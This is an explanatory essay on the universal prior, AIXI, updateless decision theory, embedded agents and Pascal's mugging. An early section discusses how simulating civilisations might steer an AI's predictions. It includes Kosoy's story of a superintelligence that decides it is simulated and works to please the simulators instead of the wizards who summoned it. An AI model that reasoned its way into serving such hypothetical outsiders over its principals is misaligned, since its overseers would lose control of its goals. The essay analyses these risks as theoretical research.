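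In Matolcsi's version, simulators outweigh the real world because they run many simulations, whereas in Christiano's they may run only one, at a place with a short description in a simple world. Matolcsi thinks the universal prior matters only in an infinite universe, where counting moments fails and a reasoner needs another way to weight them.

He traces the error mainly to asking for probabilities when the stakes differ between cases. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated Oracles for each real one. In the real world the decision settles the fate of a million planets, and in each simulation it affects one. Going to war is the right choice with a probability of only 1/1,001, but it saves about 999 planets on average, while surrender saves about one. Someone who maximises the expected number of planets saved will go to war, although the Oracle is 99.9 per cent sure that surrender will look better.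 (If the simulators control a huge world and offer a large enough reward there, the result can change, but Matolcsi regards that as a fair deal and not a trick.)

One of Matolcsi's readers argued that no one could infer the simulators' values just from being in a simulation, since almost any values could lead someone to run one. Matolcsi thinks a superintelligence could learn at least a little about which values are common. He adds that all possible simulators share an interest in having us hand power to an AI that would work out what they want and do it.

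The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that the problem goes beyond the universal prior, but takes it more seriously than most. She thinks it arises whenever a reasoner prefers simple explanations, uses hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and is intelligent enough to work out what civilisations in other universes are like. Speed priors and neural networks could meet all three conditions.

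She illustrates this with a story in which wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. The being soon understands the world's physics, but it can't explain why it is itself and not a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. Then it realises that civilisations in many simple universes would want to influence someone like it, and would simulate its point of view in particular. This explains why it is itself, so it concludes that it is in such a simulation and sets out to please the simulators instead of the wizards.

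Kosoy therefore blames priors that set the observer outside the world. They need a rule connecting the physics to the observations, and the agents' hypothesis gets a simpler rule. Her remedy, infra-Bayesian physicalism, uses hypotheses about the physical world that need no such rule. It builds on her infra-Bayesianism, a theory for reasoners whose hypotheses can't describe the whole world exactly. It evaluates complete policies instead of giving a reasoner probabilities for the next observation.

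This remedy would not remove the agents' hypotheses, but Kosoy expects them to lose their astronomical advantage. An AI could then use a confidence threshold, asking a human for advice whenever hypotheses with substantial weight disagree. Christiano estimates such a threshold could work only if the true hypothesis were within about 30 bits of the agents', a factor of about a billion in weight. He doubts removing the bridge is enough, because the agents would still gain by concentrating on important decisions. Kosoy asks what their hypothesis would then explain that the true laws of physics don't. If it explained something, such as the exact value of a physical constant, she thinks a reasoner would be right to take it seriously.

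*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* also considers a predictor that knows it is part of the world and makes the anthropic update itself. This removes the agents' original advantage but allows what the post calls simulation warfare, in which alien civilisations could build predictors of the same kind and feed them plausible records. A predictor with such a record would have to consider that it might be one of theirs.

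Steiner thinks the problem is real but minor. He set out to show that the agents would lose, but changed his mind after making some estimates. A person who receives ten million bits per second for 80 years receives about 10<sup>16</sup> bits of experience, which a program must explain. The Earth has about 10<sup>51</sup> electrons, so the program can't just list their states. It has to generate the whole universe from simple laws and then find the person, and finding the person probably takes most of the bits.

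Whether the agents can do better depends on how many people in our universe use the prior. In the earlier example, their program takes 100 bits and our world takes 400. If there is only one user, the agents need no extra bits to specify him, and their total of 500 bits is less than the camera program's 700. If there are 2<sup>300</sup> users, the agents need another 300 bits to choose among them, and their total of 800 is more than the camera program's. The totals are equal at 2<sup>200</sup> users. Even when there are many users, the first person to use the prior for a momentous decision is in danger, because "the first user" is a short description.

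But we don't have a device that calculates the universal prior, and Steiner sees no reason for the problem to carry over to approximations. Neural networks of fixed size and predictors with limited running time leave out worlds they can't simulate, and working out what the agents would want is hard without simulating them. *Some problems with making induction benign* warns that a neural network large enough to simulate the Game of Life would have the same weakness. The two claims are compatible, since a network that could evolve a civilisation in the Game of Life would have to be enormous. Kosoy gives a stronger reason to expect trouble from approximations in her review of Xu's essay, where she suggests that a very intelligent system might reason about such civilisations in general terms. She thinks it is dangerous to rely on the system being unable to do this.

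### Which premises are in dispute

Christiano's main doubt is whether advanced civilisations would want to steer the predictions. He also thinks the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because a predictor so much weaker than the agents in its hypotheses would be a poor use of computing power. His critics reject different parts of the argument.

| Critic | Premise rejected or doubted |
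|---|---|
| Cohen | That agents can learn how their world is read, would risk a lie, and offer the shortest way to make the anthropic update |
| nostalgebraist | That agents in a computable world can work out how others will use the prior |
| Wyeth | That any one world is simple enough, powerful enough and sufficiently interested in other worlds |
| Matolcsi | That the universal prior is essential to the argument, and that decisions should follow bare probabilities |
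| Kosoy | That a hypothesis must include a costly bridge from the world to the observer |
| Steiner | That anyone will be able to consult the exact prior |

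## Choosing actions with the weighted worlds

To turn weights into choices, a reasoner also needs a measure of how good each outcome is and a rule for combining the two. Under one rule, he updates the weights on everything he has observed and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Under another, he keeps the initial weights and picks the policy, a complete plan for all possible observations, that does best across all worlds taken together. The two rules usually lead to the same action, but they can differ when the outcome in one world depends on what he would do in another.

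### The formula for AIXI

Hutter's agent AIXI follows the first rule. It interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action a<sub>k</sub>, and the environment returns an observation o<sub>k</sub> and a reward r<sub>k</sub>. In chess, the reward might be +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule for an agent with a lifetime of m cycles in one line:

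a<sub>k</sub> = argmax<sub>a<sub>k</sub></sub> Σ<sub>o<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub></sub> … max<sub>a<sub>m</sub></sub> Σ<sub>o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub></sub> (r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>) Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- The last sum adds up the weights of all programs q that respond to the actions a<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>m</sub> with exactly the observations and rewards o<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub>…o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>. These include the cycles that are already over, so a program that contradicts the record drops out. This is how AIXI learns.
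- The bracket is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- Each Σ over observations and rewards averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent sees the result of one action before it chooses the next.
- The argmax returns the action that begins the best plan.

The weights don't have to sum to one, because dividing them all by the same total doesn't change which action is best. (A program that stops before cycle m drops out too, so the treatment of lost probability can affect the choice.)

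Suppose two programs fit the record, and one is exactly one bit shorter than the other, so the odds are 2 to 1 in its favor. In both worlds, a left-hand lever gives a reward of 0.6 every time. A right-hand lever never gives a reward in the more likely world and always gives a reward of 1 in the other. With one cycle left, AIXI pulls the left lever, because the right one has an expected reward of only 1/3.

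With four cycles left, pulling the left lever every time gives 2.4. If AIXI tries the right lever first, it has a one in three chance of finding that the lever gives a reward, in which case it collects 4 in total. Otherwise it goes back to the left lever and collects 1.8. The average is about 2.53, so AIXI tries the right lever. It doesn't need to be programmed to be curious, because the formula already includes the value of what an experiment might reveal.

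AIXI is uncomputable. Hutter defined a version limited to programs of l bits and t steps, which takes on the order of t × 2<sup>l</sup> steps to compute. He reports that a more practical approximation learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. The exact agent remains a theoretical standard, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound on the Legg–Hutter score, a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity.

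### Why accurate predictions aren't enough

A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it finds out when it was wrong. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if AIXI is wrong about the right-hand lever, it will find out only by pulling it.

In the example, trying the right lever is worthwhile only if the number of remaining cycles exceeds 1.5 times the odds against the generous world. At odds of 2 to 1, AIXI needs more than three cycles. If the generous world's program is ten bits longer, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and AIXI needs more than 1,536 cycles. If it is 20 bits longer, AIXI needs about 1.6 million.

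An agent with a lifetime of 1,000 cycles and a ten-bit difference will therefore pull the left lever every time and collect 600. If it is in the generous world, it could have collected 1,000. It predicts every reward correctly, so the bound on log loss holds but doesn't help it collect more. An agent that lives for ever but discounts future rewards at a constant rate can also get stuck. It faces the same choice in every cycle, so if it doesn't try the right lever at the start, it never will.

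Leike and Hutter report that, in general, AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, but not the value of actions it doesn't take. They also report that Laurent Orseau had shown that AIXI fails to approach optimal behaviour in some computable environments, and that Tor Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no agent can approach it in all of them in the strong sense, which requires the agent's shortfall to tend to zero.

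### A prior that holds an agent to one policy

Some universal priors prevent exploration almost entirely. Leike and Hutter scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1, which sets aside the problem of unlimited stakes, and construct what they call a dogmatic prior:

1. Choose any computable policy, such as "always do nothing", and a small number ε.
2. Start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ over environments.
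3. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. Once the agent departs from it, every reward is 0 for ever.
4. Give ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2.

The result is still a universal prior, because ξ gives every computable environment some weight. Let ε be 0.01. Then ν has 100 times the weight of ξ, so the agent is 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to permanent zero reward. While the agent obeys, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If it disobeys, it expects at most 1/101, even if disobeying would earn the maximum reward under ξ. It will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

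Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that gets a reward for every bit it predicts correctly. If the chosen policy is right about every third bit and wrong about the others, the agent's average reward is 1/3, and it would do better by tossing a coin. An agent that cares only about its next reward doesn't get stuck with this policy, because it loses nothing by deviating at a bit the policy is sure to get wrong.

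Such priors are hard to exclude by looking for suspicious reference machines, because the dogmatic machine is harder to spot than Müller's machine with a million coin tosses built in. An ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate Müller's. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine, and the translator in the other direction is also short if the ordinary machine, the policy and ε all have short descriptions. By the invariance theorem, switching to the dogmatic machine adds at most seven bits to a predictor's description of anything, but the same switch can make an agent do nothing for the rest of its life.

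The same problem can arise even when the mixture ξ is left out of the list of possible environments. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike shows this by pairing each environment with a twin that behaves identically under the chosen policy but punishes any departure from it, then giving the twins much more weight than the originals.

The construction doesn't show that ordinary machines are dogmatic. If it takes 30 extra bits to add "and the agent gets nothing for ever if it moves", the punishing version of a law has about a billionth of the plain version's weight. An equally long program might give the agent endless reward for moving. Such additions matter only if the machine makes the punishing version unusually short. The lever example is more worrying because it needs no contrived machine. A ten-bit difference between two plain hypotheses was enough to keep the agent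 from ever trying the better lever.

The result also undermines the usual reasons for calling AIXI optimal. AIXI gets the highest Legg–Hutter score only if the score and the agent use the same machine. If the score uses another machine, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. A policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to favour it. Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI either, since Leike and Hutter show that every policy has it. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy qualifies because, wherever a rival policy acts differently, some computable environment rewards the original choice for ever and punishes the rival's.

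The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own calculation recommends. Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and in every computable environment its average shortfall from the best reward still available tends to zero, whatever the reference machine. But an agent that has fallen into a pit it can't leave counts as optimal by this standard, because nothing it does could improve its situation. BayesExp must also take actions it considers very likely to be disastrous. Ordinary Bayesian agents can learn to act well without this extra exploration in some worlds where no mistake is permanent, provided they look further and further ahead.

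### Choosing a policy without updating

A different problem with updating is "counterfactual mugging", which Vladimir Nesov introduced on the forum LessWrong on 19 March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for 100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you 10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads.

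Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth (10,000 − 100)/2 = 4,950 on average. After the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you 100. As *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, the two most common decision theories refuse at that point, although both would have favoured agreeing in advance. (Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, and evidential decision theory judges it by what it is evidence for.)

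On 13 August, Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed a theory under which the agent pays. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an algorithm S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. A world is a program that runs S somewhere inside it. Every program that runs S on X gets the same Y. The choice of Y also determines what happens in programs that contain something logically equivalent to S, such as an accurate prediction of it.

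The agent has a list of world programs and a utility function over how all of them turn out. If its preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in the others, the utility function reduces to a weighted sum of separate utilities, one for each program. The agent chooses the output that makes this sum highest, and its observations don't change the weights.

A later version, which McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out formally, chooses a complete policy f before receiving any input. The value of a policy is

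EU(f) = Σ<sub>E</sub> M(f, E) U(E),

where E is one way in which all the worlds could turn out, M(f, E) is its probability if the agent adopts f, and U(E) is its utility. When an input arrives, the agent looks up the response in the best policy. Planning for all inputs at once helps when copies of an agent have to coordinate. If two copies receive the inputs 1 and 2, and both win only if their outputs differ, then neither can work out its best output without knowing what the other will do.

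An agent that never updates its weights can still learn from evidence, because its policy can give different responses to different observations. Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. The agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn and is scored by log loss. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders gives red a probability of 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, as Bayes's rule does. Worlds where the first ball is white don't affect which prediction is best after a red first ball, so the agent can ignore them when choosing that prediction.

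Dai leaves two large problems open. First, the agent must estimate the logical consequences of its own output, including how accurately a predictor has modelled the agent. Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" that does this. Second, somebody must translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

### A payment between two worlds

In Nesov's problem everyone agrees on the odds, because the coin is fair. With a universal prior, the two outcomes may occur in different worlds, and the odds then depend on program lengths. Suppose someone in a simple world asks you for 100. In a more complex world, a predictor gives you 10,000 if you would pay in the simple one. If you wouldn't pay, you neither gain nor lose anything in either world.

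If the complex world's program is three bits longer, the simple world has eight times its weight. Considering only these two worlds, the average value of being someone who pays is

(8 × (−100) + 1 × 10,000)/9 ≈ 1,022.

Someone who never pays gets 0, so an updateless reasoner pays, though his answer depends on the difference in length between the worlds' programs. An updating reasoner who hears the request knows that he is in the simple world, where paying can only cost him 100, so he refuses.

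| Extra bits in the complex world | Odds for the simple world | Average value of paying | Updateless choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 4,950 | Pay |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 1,022 | Pay |
| 6 | 64 to 1 | 55 | Pay |
| 7 | 128 to 1 | −22 | Refuse |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | −90 | Refuse |

The choice switches at odds of 100 to 1, a difference of about 6.6 bits. Increasing the difference from three bits to seven therefore reverses the choice, and changing the reference machine can cause that increase if the translators between the two machines are just two bits long in each direction. Real translators can be far longer, so the cautious rule of relying only on differences larger than the translators does not determine the choice here.

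As in acausal trade, the predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If the difference is three bits, paying is better as long as the predictor is right more than 54 per cent of the time about both payers and refusers.

It is harder to decide which other worlds belong in the sum. Another program, of the same length as the complex world's, might contain a predictor that takes 10,000 from people who pay. The effects of the two predictors would cancel out, leaving only the loss of 100. A reasoner who considers only one generous world cannot tell whether the full list favours payers. He would have to estimate whether worlds that reward payers have more total weight than worlds that punish them. Evidence about how agents treat those who keep bargains might help, but it comes from only one world.

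### Weights as degrees of caring

It may seem odd to pay for a benefit in a world that you know you aren't in. The choice makes more sense on an interpretation of the weights that Dai suggests in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, where he compares four:

1. Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one.
2. All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in.
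3. All possible worlds are real to some degree, and the weights measure how real each one is.
4. All possible worlds are real, and the weights express how much I care about each one.

Dai thinks the main problem with all the interpretations is that they involve arbitrary choices, such as which reference machine to use. If evolution works roughly like Bayesian updating, it needed a prior of its own, so saying that evolution gave people sensible starting beliefs doesn't solve the problem. Dai leans towards the fourth interpretation because he thinks arbitrary beliefs need a justification and arbitrary values don't.

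This interpretation makes it easier to accept a reference machine, since nobody has to show that it is the correct one. It also explains why the weights needn't change with evidence. When you learn that you are in the simple world, you know more about where you are, but you may care as much as before about what happens in the complex one. Paying 100 is then like giving up a little so that someone you care about elsewhere receives a lot. Some philosophers of physics interpret the probabilities of quantum measurements similarly, as how much a rational person cares about each of their future branches.

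The interpretation has drawbacks too. If the weights aren't credences, a reasoner can't use them to predict what he will see next. He can still bet sensibly, since placing a bet is an action with consequences in many worlds. But the convergence theorem now shows only that his predictions will become accurate in every world except for a set he doesn't care about, not that they will almost certainly become accurate. He can't tell from the theorem whether his own world is in that set.

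Evidence also can't show that his weights are wrong. One reader asked Dai why, in that case, anyone should prefer simple worlds to worlds in which everything happens to go well. Dai replied that people don't care only about the lucky worlds. He asked the reader to imagine a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real. If the reader still wouldn't spend all his money on lottery tickets, Dai argued, he already cares more about simple worlds.

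The reader thought this was a good point, but added that wishing had never worked for him, which he took as evidence about what he would experience in future. That is a belief about which world he is in, and the fourth interpretation was meant to replace such beliefs. Dai's reply describes what most people care about, but it gives someone who cares most about the lucky worlds no reason to change.

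The interpretation also requires the other worlds to exist. If only the simple world exists, a person who pays loses 100 and nobody receives anything.

### Agents inside the worlds they model

The Cartesian barrier separates AIXI from the worlds it weighs. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) represents the agent and its environment as two machines that cannot read each other's working memory. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a real agent is part of its world, so its models have to fit inside the world they describe.

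*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces environments with universes, which generate the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent weights all universes by simplicity and updates the weights on both actions and observations. An embedded agent's action is therefore evidence about which universe it is in, and so about any other agents that work as it does. AIXI learns nothing from its own choice of action, because it treats the action as an input it is free to set.

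The prisoner's dilemma shows what difference this makes. Two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. As in Hofstadter's game, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But suppose an embedded agent thinks the other player is an exact copy of itself with probability q, and is otherwise an unrelated player who cooperates half the time. The agent can expect 3q + 1.5(1 − q) from cooperating and q + 3(1 − q) from defecting, so cooperating is better if q is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

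A simplicity prior gives significant weight from the start to the possibility that the other player is a copy of the agent. If the agent's program takes 300 bits, a universe with two copies might need only ten more bits, whereas a different second player needs a program of its own. The copy therefore has 2<sup>290</sup> times the weight of any particular different player with a 300-bit program. Together, these different players can still outweigh the copy by about 1,000 to 1, because there are so many of them. But if an unrelated player matches the agent's choices half the time, each match doubles the odds for the copy. After ten matches the odds are about even, and the agent should cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that, under a universal prior over universes, the agent's policy always carries some information about the rest of the universe.

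For its predictions to converge, the agent's list of hypotheses must include the true universe, or at least something that gives it a fixed share of probability. But that universe contains the agent, and AIXI is harder to compute than any environment on its list. A world with a second AIXI in it therefore isn't on the list. Adding the missing agent doesn't solve this, because if one agent adds the other's policy to its list, its own best policy may change, and then the other agent's list is out of date.

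Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output. The program may consult the same oracle, which avoids contradictions by giving some answers at random. They also construct an alternative, a universal predictor that the programs in its own list of hypotheses can use. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses a reflective oracle for Self-AIXI, a related agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it learns nothing about other players from its own actions.

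Once this problem is solved, embedded agents learn to predict themselves and one another correctly. Meulemans and colleagues write that such an agent acts as if its actions decided which universe it lives in. If every universe is deterministic, choosing an action rules out the universes in which the agent does something else, and the agent picks the action that leaves the best ones.

This way of choosing has a weakness when the agent is already nearly certain what it will do. Suppose it is 99.99 per cent sure it will pull the left lever. Most of the universes in which it pulls the right one may be universes in which its program has malfunctioned. The agent can then treat pulling the right lever as evidence of a malfunction, judge it dangerous, and never try it. Meulemans and colleagues require every action to have some positive probability, which keeps the calculation well defined but doesn't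 make its results sensible. Their convergence theorem, like the one for AIXI, covers only predictions about what actually happens, not about what would follow from actions the agent doesn't take.

Cooperating with a copy also doesn't make the agent updateless. When someone asks it for 100, it learns that it is in the simple world and refuses. Meulemans and colleagues find theories that choose whole policies hard to formalise for agents that act repeatedly, so they leave those theories aside.

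### How long an agent should keep updating

Supporters of updateless decision theory argue that an agent that updates will want to stop if it can rewrite its own code and foresees problems like Nesov's. They say it will turn itself into an agent that keeps the bargains it would have wanted to make, so they ask why anyone should build it to update in the first place.

Wyeth answers in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (July 2025). He accepts that a sufficiently capable agent would stop updating for the sake of future decisions, but sees no reason why it should ignore what it already knows. In his example, Omega tosses a coin and offers 10 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays 1,000, but only to someone who would have turned down the 10. Turning down the 10 is worth 500 on average and accepting it is worth 5, so anyone who hears of the offer before the toss should plan to turn it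 down. But if Wyeth learned that the coin had landed tails before he heard of the offer, he thinks it would be best to take the 10. He also asks what an agent should do if Omega keeps coming back to demand another 10 because of the same toss.

Wyeth's main objection concerns agents that start from the universal prior. Their designers already know a great deal about which world they live in, but an updateless agent would keep making sacrifices for worlds the designers have ruled out, which he calls paying a tax. In the two-world example with a difference of three bits, the agent would lose 100,000 in the simple world over 1,000 such requests. Updating agents with different priors can come to agree as evidence accumulates, but the updateless agent's prior "never washes out". An earlier post of his, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, argues that the demand for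 consistency, taken to extremes, can conflict with learning.

Wyeth recommends that an agent keep updating at least until it knows as much as its builders. The builders could prevent it from rewriting itself until then, or try to design it so that it doesn't want to. Someone drawn to updateless decision theory should apply it from their current beliefs onwards. They would then agree to Nesov's bargain for a coin that Omega will toss tomorrow, but would refuse to pay 100 for the sake of a world they already know isn't theirs.

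The objection assumes that only our own universe matters. Someone who cares about the complex world would consider the payment worthwhile. Wyeth replies that this person would still need an agent whose prior nearly matches their own, and Wyeth doubts that a fully specified objective prior exists for both to share. If the complex world's program is three bits longer than the simple world's on the agent's machine but seven bits longer on the designer's, the agent will pay every time the designer would refuse, and nothing it observes will change that.

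## Small probabilities and very large stakes

In the bargain between two worlds, the reward was 10,000, so paying 100 became a mistake once the complex world's program was seven bits longer than the simple world's. If the reward is 10<sup>100</sup> instead, a hundred extra bits cut the complex world's weight to about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup> of the simple world's, but multiplying that by the reward still gives about 8 × 10<sup>69</sup>. An updateless reasoner would keep paying 100 until the difference reached 326 bits. A short program can describe numbers far larger than 10<sup>100</sup>.

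### Numbers that outgrow their descriptions

The computer scientist Donald Knuth devised a notation for very large numbers in which 3↑3 is 3<sup>3</sup>, or 27, and each further arrow repeats the previous operation. So 3↑↑3 is 3<sup>27</sup>, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s in it. If an extra arrow adds five bits to a program, it divides the program's weight by 32, but the number the program describes becomes too large to write out in digits.

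Let B(n) be the largest number that any program of up to n bits prints before it halts. B(n) eventually exceeds every computable function f(n). A program that prints f(n) + 1 needs a fixed number of bits for f, say 200, and about 2 log<sub>2</sub> n bits for n. At n = 1,000 the total is only about 220 bits, so B(1,000) is larger than f(1,000), and the same is true for every larger n. The weights 2<sup>−n</sup> shrink at a computable rate, so B(n) grows faster than they shrink.

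### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky turned this into a story in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. His claim is more complicated than it sounds, because it requires a larger universe that runs ours as a simulation and an operator who is in touch with the stranger. Yudkowsky therefore gives it a probability written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplying that probability by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives practically 3↑↑↑↑3.

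*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) tells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>). The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one.

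Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to name a single probability before he heard the promise, instead of letting the probability fall as the promise grew. Yudkowsky objects in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that 10<sup>18</sup> days is too few to show the real difficulty, since he would happily give the mugger less than one chance in 10<sup>18</sup>. Under the universal prior, a story that takes 60 bits to specify is already that improbable. Even a promise of 10<sup>100</sup> lives is offset if the mugger's story takes more than 332 bits, which it might. But to offset a promise of a googolplex of lives, 10 to the power 10<sup>100</sup>, the story would have to be more than 10<sup>100</sup> bits long, and it is much shorter than that.

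A common reply is that the mugger is just as likely to kill people if you pay as if you refuse, so the two possibilities cancel out. Yudkowsky answers that nothing makes them cancel exactly. If each has a probability of about 10<sup>−30</sup> and they differ by one part in a trillion, the difference is 10<sup>−42</sup>, which a googolplex of lives still overwhelms. One of his readers pointed out that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance, which favours paying. Another replied that anyone making such a threat has a strong motive to exaggerate. That is a good reason to distrust the mugger, but it can't lower the probability by a factor of a googolplex.

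### De Blanc's theorem

The problem arises even without a mugger. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) considered an agent that makes a single choice and sees a single number in return. He proved that when a program can calculate the agent's utility function, expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded, meaning that the utility of every outcome lies between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling.

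The version for an agent that acts repeatedly comes from de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*. It has four assumptions:

1. The prior gives every computable environment a positive probability.
2. A program can calculate a positive lower limit for that probability from the environment's description. For the universal prior, 2<sup>−length</sup> will do.
3. Utility depends only on the sequence of things the agent perceives.
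4. For any target, however high, a program can find a finite series of perceptions that continues the record so far and guarantees at least that much utility.

The theorem is that the expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If the fourth assumption also holds for bad outcomes, the expected utility is undefined.

The proof builds a series of environments whose utilities grow faster than their weights shrink. In terms of program lengths, it goes like this:

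1. Take the program of up to n bits that prints B(n).
2. Put it inside an environment that reproduces the record so far, whatever the agent does, and then shows the agent perceptions worth at least B(n). This adds a fixed number of bits, c.
3. The environment has a weight of at least 2<sup>−(n+c)</sup>. It fits the record perfectly, so updating on the record doesn't lower its probability.
4. For every large enough n, B(n) is greater than 2<sup>n+c</sup>, so the environment adds more than 1 to the expected utility.
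5. There are infinitely many such environments, and a sum with infinitely many terms greater than 1 can't settle on a finite number.

De Blanc regards the third assumption as the most questionable, since it is like caring about your perceptions of your family instead of your family. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* avoids the assumption by considering people the agent never sees. For each number m, a world program can contain our whole record and also create 2<sup>m</sup> happy people out of sight. If the fixed part of the program takes C bits and m takes about 2 log<sub>2</sub> m bits, the world's weight is about 2<sup>−C</sup>/m<sup>2</sup>. Its contribution to the expected number of happy people is then about 2<sup>m−C</sup>/m<sup>2</sup>, which grows without limit as m increases. Someone who values each happy life equally therefore has the same problem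 as de Blanc's agent, and the argument doesn't need B(n).

### Why no option comes out ahead

Having unbounded values doesn't require a reasoner to pay the mugger. The environments in de Blanc's proof ignore what the agent does, so they contribute the same infinite total to paying and to refusing. Comparing the two options world by world cancels these contributions but still doesn't settle the choice, because adding a few bits to each environment's program can make it reward only people who pay, or only people who refuse. The mugger's threat is one term in this comparison, and longer programs with higher stakes always exist favoring each option.

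Suppose that in successive worlds, ordered by program length, the advantage of paying over refusing is 1, −3, 9, −27, …, and the worlds' probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …. Multiplying each advantage by its probability gives 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.69, 2.53, …, so the running totals are 0.5, −0.25, 0.875, −0.81, 1.72, …. However many worlds the reasoner considers, paying looks better if the number is odd and worse if it is even.

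Christiano proved in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) that no cleverer way of evaluating such a gamble will work. If we group the worlds in pairs from the beginning, the contributions of each pair sum to less than zero (−0.25, −0.56 and so on). A mixture of gambles that are all worse than nothing should be worse than nothing. But we can also set aside the first world, which is good, and pair up the rest. Then every pair is good (0.375, 0.84 and so on), so the whole gamble should be better than nothing. The proof needs only outcomes that keep getting more extreme in both directions and the principle about mixtures, which Christiano calls weak dominance. It doesn't assume that preferences can be expressed as numbers.

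### Changing the values

The simplest response is to keep the prior and put a ceiling and a floor on utility. If every outcome is worth between −1,000 and 1,000, the expected utility of every gamble is also in that range. AIXI avoids the problem because its rewards are bounded and its lifetime is finite. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to any continuous utility function and prove that a best policy exists. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if the very distant future makes little difference to its value. If each observation comes from a finite list, any such function already has a ceiling. A utility function that counts the 1s before the first 0 has no ceiling, but it isn't continuous, because after any run of 1s the final count could still be far higher.

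A ceiling on utility makes the sums converge, but it doesn't by itself defeat the mugger. A contributor to *Why aren’t bounded utilities the default assumption?* objects that the bounds are arbitrary and that the mugging still works if they are wide. The table shows what happens if paying costs 1 unit, the mugger's story has a probability of 2<sup>−100</sup>, and he promises the best possible outcome.

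| Highest possible utility | Expected value of the promise | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | Refuse |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 0.8 | Refuse |
| 10<sup>31</sup> | 8 | Pay |
| 10<sup>40</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | Pay |

The answer also depends on the reference machine. If the story is ten bits shorter on another machine, a reasoner with a ceiling of 10<sup>30</sup> pays too.

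A low ceiling also has a drawback, which *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates with a story about the devil. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Each swap looks excellent. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket that gives 10<sup>50,000</sup> years with probability less than 10<sup>−21</sup>, and you die that night.

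"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" proves that every theory for evaluating gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features: it is reckless, timid or nontransitive. A reckless theory gives up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. A timid theory sometimes rejects a slightly lower chance of success, however much better the prize. A nontransitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Maximising expected value is reckless if values are unbounded and timid if they have an upper limit.

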